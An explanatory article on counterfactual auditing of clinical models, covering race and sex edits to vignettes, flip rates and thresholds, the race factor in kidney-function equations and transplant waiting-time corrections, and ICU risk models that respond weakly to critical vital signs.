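# Counterfactual audits of clinical decision-support models: testing for bias and instability by changing the input

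## Testing a medical model by changing one input

A counterfactual audit tests a clinical decision-support model, which is software that takes in patient data and returns a risk score, diagnosis, triage level or treatment suggestion for a clinician or patient to act on. The auditor runs a case through the model, changes one detail, runs it again and compares the two outputs. Auditors use the method to look for bias, where a patient's race, sex or income changes the output without a medical reason, and instability, where a trivial change such as a misspelling does.

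*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) includes a simple pair of this kind. In the first version, a 24-year-old man has had loose stools, abdominal pain and fever for six weeks, and a scan shows inflammation in separate patches of his bowel. The question is which biopsy finding would be most specific to his condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose noncaseating granulomas, small clusters of immune cells that point to Crohn's disease. It chose the same answer when "woman" replaced "man" in the case.

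In this pair, changing the patient's sex did not change the model's answer, and it should not have, because granulomas point to Crohn's disease in either sex. If the answer had changed, the auditor would still have to find out whether the new word was the cause. Some models give different answers to exactly the same text on two runs, and auditors call the rate at which this happens the instability floor. In other cases, such as lower abdominal pain, the patient's sex is medically relevant, so a different answer could be the right one. An auditor cannot resolve these questions with a single pair, so audits use hundreds or thousands.

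Everything except the edit has to stay fixed, including what the model has already seen. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested four large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a case and answer in words. Each LLM divided priority for a treatment between two patients, then did so again after the researchers added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds. The researchers ran the second step both in the same conversation, where the model could see its first answer, and in a fresh one. In 16 of 32 combinations of model and background detail, the two set-ups produced measurably different shifts in priority. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of the added sentence alone should therefore start a fresh conversation each time.

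### What the models take in and return

Many hospital models take in structured data such as age, laboratory results and diagnosis codes. In *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that return a label, risk score or classification from generative models, which write new text. A risk score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the hospital chooses a threshold for acting on it, such as alerting a nurse whenever the score reaches 0.20. An LLM can take a vignette, which is a short written patient case, and reply in sentences. The auditor then has to extract a decision from each reply before comparing them.

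One decision that auditors often examine is triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Most American emergency departments (94%, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023)) use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI. It has five levels, and the numbering runs against intuition: 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. A nurse works through four questions in order:

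- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or imaging, will the patient need? Several means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
- Are the vital signs in a high-risk range? For an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise the urgency.

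Under-triage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the case warrants, and it is the more dangerous error because a sick patient waits. It is also common in human triage. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and others that found under-triage of older patients and of minority patients of all ages. In one study of Veterans Affairs hospitals, Black patients received less urgent scores than white patients. A model trained on past triage decisions can learn these patterns, and the same decisions are a poor standard for evaluating it.

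### Three kinds of edit

What counts as a good response depends on what the auditor changed.

| Edit | Example | Response to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "man" becomes "woman" | Usually no change |
| Rewording or typing error | "short of breath" becomes "shrot of breath" | No change |
| Clinical finding | Heart rate of 84 becomes 128 | A change in a known direction: more urgent, or at least no less |

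Testing a model by changing one input is an idea from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models in a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the change should matter, and the tester checks that the output moves in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. In tests of five systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative, swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of the judgements. Adding a plainly negative phrase such as "You are lame" to a message made one commercial system's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests.

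An identity label is any wording that states or signals who the patient is, such as race, sex, income or a name. Changing one is usually expected to leave the model's output unchanged, but some of these facts carry medical information. In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021), van Aken, Herrmann and Löser edited the patient's gender in hospital notes, and one model lowered its estimate of urinary tract disorders for men. The researchers judged this medically plausible, given the difference in anatomy. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to decide, case by case, which changes in output have a medical reason.

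Rewordings and typing errors need less judgement, provided they preserve the meaning. Auditors can also compare the effect of an identity edit with the amount of change that harmless rewording causes (the paraphrase baseline).

When the changed input is a clinical finding, the auditor can sometimes calculate the exact answer in advance. In another of the pairs that Purkayastha and colleagues recorded, a patient weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram and the target is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical LLM, gave that answer, and it gave 3,000 units when the weight was changed to 100 kg. Usually the auditor knows only the direction in which the answer should change. A heart rate of 128 should not make a patient less urgent, but the ESI guidance at that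 point is for the nurse to reconsider the urgency level, and it does not specify a new one.

An audit needs clinical edits as well as identity and spelling edits. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that these tests check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. A model that put every patient at level 3 would pass every identity and spelling test despite being useless. Only a clinical edit that should change the level would reveal the problem.

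### What an accuracy score leaves out

Evaluators usually grade a model by comparing its answers with known correct ones and reporting a single score. Van Aken and colleagues showed that models with similar scores can respond differently to a patient's demographic details. They took three models that predict diagnoses and deaths from hospital admission notes, and edited the mention of age, gender or ethnicity across 9,829 notes. For diagnoses, the models' AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, ranged only from 82.8% to 83.8%. PubMedBERT scored highest, but its predicted diagnoses also changed the most when a note mentioned gender or ethnicity.

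Reporting accuracy separately for each group of patients helps, but it has problems of its own. Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020), in *FairLens*, audited a diagnosis model this way, without changing any input. They divided hospital patients by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance into 432 groups and ranked the groups by how far the model's predictions departed from the recorded diagnoses. The worst group contained 16 patients. With so few people chance plays a large part, and real groups also differ in their illnesses and in the care they have received, so a gap in performance does not show that the model responded to identity. A paired test avoids both difficulties. Van Aken and colleagues' training data included only seven transgender patients, but the researchers could write the word into every test note, and all three models then predicted a slightly lower risk of death. (Group comparisons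 do catch something that paired tests miss: a model that handles a disease badly will fail the people who most often have it, whatever label the auditor puts on them.)

A model's answers can also change while its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 cases about men and gets 80 right, then answers the same cases about women and again gets 80 right. It may have got 70 cases right both times, 10 right only for men and 10 right only for women. The patient's sex would then have changed whether the model was right in 20 of the 100 cases, but an accuracy table would show no difference. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) found a related result in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*. When they changed only the gender in difficult published cases, the accuracy of three GPT models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on gender-neutral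 versions, but the models' written explanations still showed bias.

In the study by Purkayastha and colleagues, a short prefix giving race and sex changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers to medical exam questions, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B was the most accurate of the six models, at 87.1%, but still changed 16.0% of its answers, so a high exam score does not guarantee stable answers. These figures do not measure bias alone, because the researchers' software inserted an age of 45 when it found none at the start of a question. A question about a newborn might therefore begin with a 45-year-old man. Some answers might also have changed if the models had been run again on the same input.

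Paired tests also have a practical advantage: they can be run without knowing the correct answer. This matters in medicine because a patient's record shows only the treatment they received, and nurses often assign the wrong ESI level.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word for three different things, and a model can pass a test in one sense while failing it in another.

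So far, "counterfactual" has meant an edited input. For example, an auditor changes "man" to "woman", leaves the rest of the text alone and runs the model again. This measures the model's response to the label and requires no theory of how sex or race affects health.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked a harder question: what would this person's whole record look like if the person had belonged to a different group? Someone of another race might have lived in a different neighbourhood, held different insurance and seen doctors more or less often, and all of that would appear in the data. Let A be the protected attribute, X the rest of the record, and Ŷ(a) the prediction the model would make had A been a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take,

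P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

This means that each prediction would be equally likely for this individual if the attribute had been different. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables influence which. The calculation has three steps: abduction, which infers the person's unobserved background factors from the record; action, which sets the attribute to its new value; and prediction, which computes the effects of the change, including the new record and the model's output.

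Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but are no more likely to be aggressive or have accidents. An insurer who sets prices by colour will overcharge these people, even without recording race.

A numerical example shows how much this question differs from a word swap. Say a driver's liking for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for that race and 0 otherwise, U is aggression, and accident risk equals U. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. An insurer who predicts risk as X − A correctly predicts 2. If an auditor changes only the label, to A = 0, the prediction rises to 3 and the model appears biased. But if the driver had really been of another race, U would still be 2, X would have been 2, and the prediction would have stayed at 2, so this predictor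 is fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition. An insurer who uses X alone gets the opposite results. The word swap doesn't change the prediction, because race is not an input, but the causal calculation moves it from 3 to 2.

The causal version is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but it depends heavily on the equations. Kusner and colleagues accept that data cannot fully test them. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that somebody must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that in practice the definition amounts to a much simpler rule, that predictions should have the same distribution in every group. That rule would be a poor fit for a disease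 that really is more common in one group.

Kusner and colleagues' most direct remedy is to build predictions only from variables that the protected attribute does not influence. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) consider this infeasible for health records, because race or sex could influence most of what a record contains. Word swaps are far easier to carry out, and they are still informative as long as nobody takes a pass as proof that the model treats groups fairly.

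The third meaning reverses the procedure. The analyst chooses a different output, then searches for the smallest plausible change to the patient's data that would produce it. This search requires no causal model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such changes, which they called counterfactual explanations, to tell people why a computer had made a decision about them. One of their examples is a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. For one woman, the explanation was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3.

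Such an explanation can be evidence of bias, but not evidence that bias is absent. If the smallest change that alters the output includes the person's race, the output depended on race. Race may still have mattered when it does not appear, because the search reports only some of the changes that would have altered the output. Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts law students' grades. The explanations for Black students included a change of race and those for white students did not, though the same model scored both groups.

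### Flip rates and thresholds

The usual summary of a paired test is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's decision differs between the original and the edited version. If D(x) is the decision on the original case and D(x′) the decision on the edited one,

flip rate = (number of cases where D(x) ≠ D(x′)) ÷ (total number of cases).

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar measure for the causal version of the idea. Its "Unfairness Score" is the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information were different.

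A flip rate is easy to understand, but it depends on the alert threshold. For example, a hospital might use a logistic risk model, which converts a weighted sum of inputs, z, to a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and send an alert when the score is at least 0.20. One patient has a z of −1.45 and a score of 0.190, so there is no alert. An edit that adds 0.10 to z raises the score to 0.206 and triggers an alert, so the decision flips. An edit to a second patient's record adds 0.98 to z and raises the score from 0.60 to 0.80, but the decision doesn't flip because both scores are above the threshold. The flip rate is 50%, and the only flip comes from the edit that changed z by about a tenth as much as the other.

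A hospital's flip rate likewise depends on its patients' original scores. An edit that adds 0.10 to z flips the decision for patients whose original scores lie between about 0.184 and 0.20, and no others. If 30 patients in 1,000 fall in that band, the flip rate is 3%. At a hospital where only 5 in 1,000 do, the same model and edit give a flip rate of 0.5%. An auditor who looked only at flip rates would conclude that the model was six times as biased in the first hospital.

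A change in a patient's score can matter even if it doesn't flip the model's yes-or-no prediction. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 could change what a doctor does after reading the score, or move the patient up a queue for a scarce bed. An auditor can also miss changes in the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI) by reducing it to a yes-or-no question. If the question is whether the patient is at level 1 or 2, a move from level 5 to level 3 doesn't appear in the results.

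Gibson and colleagues reported both the flip rate and the average change in the probability assigned to the second patient. They counted a flip when that probability rose from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. They describe flip rates as "easier to read but threshold-sensitive", and they chose the number of runs to measure the average change precisely, because measuring flip rates as precisely would have taken an impractical number of runs.

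An average can hide changes in individual scores. If an edit raises one patient's score by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2, the average change is zero. Kusner and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each individual because a model can look fair on average while strongly favouring half the people and strongly harming the rest. A flip count would register those changes if they crossed the threshold, but it discards their direction, as *Instability Floors* (2026) notes of its own yes-or-no outcomes, which include hospital admission and opioid prescription. Twenty flips that all deny treatment to the same group count the same as ten flips in each direction. An audit should therefore report each pair's scores before and after the edit, where the model provides them, and each changed decision with its direction and the threshold that produced it.

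## The race term in the kidney function equation

The equation that determines when American kidney patients can start waiting for a transplant is a model simple enough to audit on paper. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly requires giving the patient a tracer and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) instead, using a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly.

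In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation:

eGFR = 141 × C × 0.993^age × S × R

C depends on creatinine (Scr, in mg/dL). Up to a level κ, which is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, C is (Scr/κ)^α, with α equal to −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Above κ, C is (Scr/κ)^−1.209, so the estimate falls more steeply as creatinine rises. S is 1.018 for women and 1 for men. R, the race factor, is 1.159 for patients recorded as Black and 1 for everyone else. An auditor can read the effect of a race edit directly from R, because changing the record to "Black" raises every patient's estimate by 15.9%. The instability floor is zero because the formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

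A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4 mg/dL has an eGFR of 19.2 without the race factor and 22.3 with it. Under US policy, patients can begin to gain waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR is 20 or less (Medical Xpress, 2022), so this man would qualify if his record listed him as white but not if it listed him as Black. If he were listed as Black, he would not qualify until his creatinine reached about 3.7, compared with about 3.3 otherwise. Changing the recorded race from white to Black flips the decision only for patients whose eGFR without the race factor is between about 17.3 and 20, but it inflates the estimate for all the others too.

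The factor had an empirical basis. CKD-EPI fitted its equation to 8,254 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly, and at the same creatinine, age and sex, the Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that investigators suggested greater muscle mass as the explanation. The edit shows that the formula uses race, but not whether 22 or 19 is closer to this man's real GFR. Determining that requires measured kidney function, and deciding what the formula should do with the answer also requires evidence about patient outcomes.

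### Accuracy after the change

Critics of the factor argued that race is a social category, and that a single multiplier ignores the differences among the people it covers. In 2021 CKD-EPI published a replacement, fitted to the same 8,254 people without race:

eGFR = 142 × C × 0.9938^age × S

C and S work as before, but refitting the equation without its last factor changed the other numbers: α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, the exponent above κ is −1.200, and S is 1.012 for women. The 55-year-old man now gets 20.5, between his two earlier values and still just above the threshold.

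The group tested several versions of the equation on another 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured, 579 of them Black. The table shows how far off the typical estimate was, in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface. A plus sign means it was too high.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
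| 2009, race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine plus cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The last three equations would pass a race-swap test, since race is not an input. But in the two that rely on creatinine alone, the gap between the groups' errors is 7.6, more than double the 3.2 of the equation that used race. The 2021 creatinine equation replaced an overestimate for Black patients with an underestimate of about the same size, and most of the error it added was in the estimates for other patients.

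Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test had a measured GFR below 30, so the average error across the whole group is weak evidence about the error in patients near the transplant threshold of 20.

Hsu and colleagues judged race-free creatinine equations less favourably than the CKD-EPI team did. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, compares the two sets of results and reports that Hsu and colleagues found larger bias and poorer accuracy when they left race out. The problem persisted after they accounted for other influences on creatinine, including body composition, which counts against the idea that race was only a proxy for muscle. Both teams saw a solution in cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates how well the kidneys filter. In Hsu and colleagues' cystatin C equations, adding race did not improve accuracy.

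Small errors in estimated kidney function can change a diagnosis that depends on a cut-off. CKD-EPI estimated that switching from the 2009 to the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the number of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million. The number among all other adults would fall from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Some Black patients would get earlier treatment, while others would get an unnecessary diagnosis. Some non-Black patients would lose a diagnosis they needed.

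The best defence of the race term is that underestimating Black patients' kidney function can harm them too, because an eGFR that is too low can lead a doctor to cut a drug's dose or withhold it. In *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, published by the American science advocacy group ACSH, a physician writes that "my duty to my patient is predictive accuracy". This is a sound argument against simply deleting the factor, which left the largest error in the table. It is a weaker defence of the 2009 equation, which overestimated Black patients' kidney function in the same test. It is weaker still where a cystatin C test is available, because the combined equation was more accurate for Black patients than the one with the race factor.

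Laboratories and health systems have not all adopted the 2021 equation. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without the Black adjustment, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. That equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for non-Black people, who make up most of Europe's patients. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that US health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. Drug dosing is one area where the change is incomplete. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging nationwide use of race-free eGFR in medication decisions.

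### Giving back waiting time

The transplant system moved faster. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, banned race-based eGFR for transplant purposes from July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, it also required every kidney transplant programme to look for Black candidates who should have qualified sooner and apply to have their waiting time backdated, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

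To qualify for a correction, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American and have had an eGFR calculated with a race-based formula. According to OPTN, the programme must also document that the eGFR was over 20 with race in the calculation and would have been 20 or less without it. This is a counterfactual audit of one patient at a time, and the remedy is years of waiting time credit. UNOS says the patients' kidney health was "inaccurately estimated", but the rule compares one estimate with another, so a patient can qualify without anyone knowing their true GFR.

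The latest counts come from a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, summarised in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The study included 56,344 Black candidates, and 21,119 candidates received corrections between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, the largest was 21.2 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The wait for a kidney averages three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a gain of 1.7 years is substantial.

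The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. The rate among all other candidates did not jump significantly, and it fell at the same pace. The policy therefore probably caused the initial rise but not the later decline, although a before-and-after study cannot rule out the effect of some other change at the same time.

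*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for a correction, of whom only 109 received one. Of the other 165, 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. The policy also could not help people whose inflated eGFR had kept them from being referred to a transplant centre at all.

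Before the policy changed, some Black patients' eGFR was calculated as if they were not Black, so hospital records provided a rough natural experiment. Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) reports that these patients joined the waiting list earlier than those coded as Black. The time until they needed dialysis or a transplant did not change, so there was no sign that the label affected the course of their disease.

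A hospital could also reasonably choose a different equation depending on whether it wants the best estimate of GFR or equal waiting time for Black and white patients. Elaine Ku and colleagues compared the race-free equations by how much waiting time patients in each group could accrue before starting dialysis. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, Ku says that the creatinine equation may reduce the racial difference the most, and that a difference remains with the creatinine–cystatin C equation, the most accurate one in the table above. One possible reason is that kidney disease seems to progress faster in Black patients, so they spend less time below the threshold before their kidneys fail.

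### Race in other clinical formulas

Kidney function is the best-known case in a wider movement. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that more and more hospitals and medical specialties are giving up tools that take race into account.

Removing race reduced accuracy much less in a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally next time. The original calculator lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which could steer them towards another caesarean, which has a higher risk of complications. Dana Gossett, an obstetrician at NYU Langone, says the error was to treat differences in the data as biological when a patient's prenatal care, birth attendant and support matter far more. A replacement without race appeared in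 2021, and AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* reports that the new calculator's predictions closely match actual outcomes and that it ranks patients about as well as the old one. According to The Hospitalist, the University of Maryland Medical System removed race from eGFR and later from a tool for diagnosing urinary tract infections.

Other calculators still include race. The most prominent example in Pharmacy Times (2026) is the 2013 pooled cohort equation, which estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease.

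The effects of removing race can be hard to see in totals. In 2024, the US index for grading donated kidneys, on which a lower score means a better kidney, dropped the donor's race. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compared the years before and after. Surgeons transplanted 66.9% of kidneys from Black donors before the change and 71.5% after it, but the share fell within each of the four score bands. The overall share could rise while each band's share fell because the new scoring moved many kidneys out of the worst band, which surgeons mostly reject. That band held 1,519 kidneys from Black donors before the change and 770 after.

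Race can also be used to adjust for differences between patients when comparing care providers. Medicare rates dialysis centres partly on patient deaths, and it adjusted for patients' race and ethnicity until officials stopped collecting some of that information in July 2025. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026), thousands of centres could now appear better or worse with no change in their care.

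Explicit race terms are rare. In *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues examined 690 clinical decision instruments listed on MDCalc, a website that doctors use for such calculations, and found that 13 used race or ethnicity as an input. They caution that a race term can sometimes correct for poorer data about one group. They also found possible sources of bias besides the inputs. White people made up 73% of the participants in the studies behind the instruments, and about a quarter of the instruments predict outcomes that researchers could record only by following patients over time, which is easier with wealthier patients. An auditor could not detect bias in the other 677 instruments by editing a race field, because they don't have one.

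## Hospital risk models that miss critical changes

A hospital risk model can fail by barely changing its risk score when a patient's vital signs become dangerous. This is the opposite of the failure that auditors use race edits to find, in which a model reacts to something it should ignore. An ordinary accuracy score may not reveal this insensitivity, because few patients in a typical test set have dangerous vital signs.

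In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) altered healthy patients' data to make them look sick, then checked whether risk models responded. They mainly tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained several kinds on public hospital records, mainly a set of 21,139 stays in which 13.2% of the patients died. The simplest was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Others combined many decision trees. The neural networks included a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the measurements in time order, and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

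The researchers started with five real patients who had survived and whose vital signs had stayed in healthy ranges. They chose one vital sign, such as breathing rate, and went through its observed range one unit at a time. At each step, their software generated 48 hourly readings scattered around the new value and left every other measurement unchanged. This could turn a healthy patient into one who took 40 breaths a minute for two days. In other test cases, they changed two or six vital signs together, or the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases. The researchers labelled the rest using published normal ranges and the rule that a model should predict death for a patient whose readings stayed critical.

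Twelve of the cases came from a different procedure, gradient ascent. The software calculated which small changes to a healthy patient's readings would most increase the LSTM's error, made them, and repeated the process. Because the original patient had survived, each step raised the predicted risk of death. The resulting cases showed patients getting steadily worse over the 48 hours.

### How many dangerous cases the models missed

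The table shows how often three of the models gave a dangerous case a risk above the alert threshold of 0.22.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign worsening | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs worsening | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

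Pias and colleagues report that the models missed an average of 66% of serious cases, but the models failed in very different ways. Logistic regression and the LSTM recognised almost the same share of cases with one critical vital sign, but did well on different conditions. Logistic regression responded to low blood oxygen, which the LSTM missed. The LSTM responded to both very low and very high systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). Logistic regression could not respond to both because it gives each input a fixed weight, so its score can only rise or only fall as the input increases.

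Logistic regression did worst when six vital signs were critically high at once. It gave every one of these cases a lower risk of death than the healthy patient the case was built from. Thirteen of the model's 17 measurements had negative weights, so raising several of them together lowered the score.

The channel-wise LSTM gave an equally strange result on the coma scale. It predicted a 0.01 risk of death for a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but had no motor response. When the motor score improved from 1 to 3 on a six-point scale, the predicted risk rose to 0.58. The starting patient is unusual because the researchers tested every combination of scores, including ones doctors may rarely see, but an improvement in one score should not multiply the predicted risk of death by 58.

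The 12 worsening patients are weaker evidence because the software built them by following the LSTM's gradients towards its alert threshold, which gave the LSTM an advantage over the other two models. Even so, its average scores on the cases it caught were only 0.22 or 0.23.

Other model designs did better on some vital signs. A transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, responded more strongly than the LSTM and detected both very high and very low systolic blood pressure, but it missed very slow breathing and high fevers. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs except very fast breathing.

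A patient with one critical vital sign might well survive, so a missed "death" label is not always a mistake. The direction and size of the change in predicted risk are better evidence. Rapid breathing raised the channel-wise LSTM's average risk only to 0.05, and very low body temperature raised it to between 0.01 and 0.08. Scores that low would have given a doctor little reason to check on the patient. In Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), the senior researcher, Danfeng Daphne Yao, says most of the models they evaluated "cannot recognize critical health events". That is a fair summary of these models, but Pias and colleagues trained them themselves, following published research designs, so the results don't show how the products that hospitals buy would perform.

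The study's second task was to predict whether cancer patients would survive for five years. The researchers edited tumour size, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, and tumour grade, a rating of how abnormal the cells look. The breast cancer model raised no alert for any tumour size, even at 986 mm, the largest tested. It caught 74.4% of cases with the most extensive lymph node involvement and none with less extensive involvement. When all three features were severe, it caught at least 90% of cases.

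The researchers also changed the tumour grade to 4, the most aggressive, in the records of women who had survived. The model raised an alert for only 6.7% of them, which the researchers considered far too few. However, 79% of patients with grade 4 tumours in the source registry survived five years, so if the model had raised an alert for every such patient, most of the alerts would have been wrong. The lung cancer model looks better, with alerts for 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph node cases. But 84% of the lung patients in its data had died, and a model trained on such data will readily predict death.

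### Why patient records teach a weak response

Critical values are rare in the training data, where most readings cluster around the middle of the range. Models are trained to be right on average, so errors at the extremes have little effect on training. Pias and colleagues also found that patients who died and those who survived had fairly similar averages and spreads for individual vital signs. A model trained only on these records has no other way to learn that six breaths a minute is an emergency.

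Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safer in a model's predictions. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a neural network that produces a separate risk curve for each input, so readers can see what the model has learned. In its curves for intensive-care deaths, risk rises with systolic blood pressure but drops slightly at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatment at those levels and it works. The model has learned how patients with very high blood pressure fare when doctors treat them. A hospital that delayed treatment because of the lower score would be delaying the care that lowered it.

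Missing measurements also distort the curves. Nurses often skip a test because the patient seems well, and the people preparing the data then fill the gap with an average or normal value. *Neural Additive Models* shows that this can produce a sudden dip in risk at the average value, where the untested, mostly healthy patients were placed. Pias and colleagues' data also contained filled gaps, but their neural networks received a marker showing which values were real.

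Developers usually handle rare outcomes by giving them more weight in training or by blending existing examples to create new ones. Pias and colleagues tried three such methods and found little benefit, and some responses got worse. Blending the records of patients who died produces more records like theirs, so it cannot add a kind of emergency that none of them had.

One proposed safeguard is to put simple medical rules ahead of the model, so that an obviously critical reading triggers an alert without a prediction. Another is software that flags any patient who looks unlike the training data, though a strict setting would flag too many people for staff to check. Developers can also simulate conditions missing from the training data before a model goes into use. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) does this for mass casualty incidents, in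 which arrivals surge, resources shrink and care slows down.

Engineers sometimes limit how much a model's output can change for a given change in input, so that small errors in the data have little effect. Pias and colleagues warn that this limit can also weaken the model's response when a patient's condition really does deteriorate.

### Changing vital signs in intensive-care notes

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested eight LLMs on admission notes for 1,001 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two versions of the note. The raw version kept the doctor's account of the illness, medical history and medication, while the template version listed only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs.

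One of the notes describes a 67-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer and a heart rate of 94, which the edited version changes to 120. The researchers made 166,731 such edits, each to a single variable. They sorted the values of each vital sign into bands from "very low" to "very high" and drew up to five new values from each band. The LLMs then predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges their length of stay would fall into.

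When a vital sign was edited, a prediction moved in the correct direction if the predicted risk rose for a value further from normal or fell for a value closer to normal. A model whose predictions moved at random would be right about half the time. These are the results for predicting death, for four of the models and the average of all eight.

| Model | Accuracy, raw notes | Correct direction, raw | Flip rate, raw | Correct direction, template | Flip rate, template |
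|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B | 28% | 73.1% | 0.9% | 90.1% | 32.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 82% | 54.8% | 4.0% | 82.4% | 10.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 71% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 88.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 64.6% | 4.1% | 82.4% | 1.6% |
| Average of eight | 62% | 67.1% | 4.4% | 87.9% | 21.9% |

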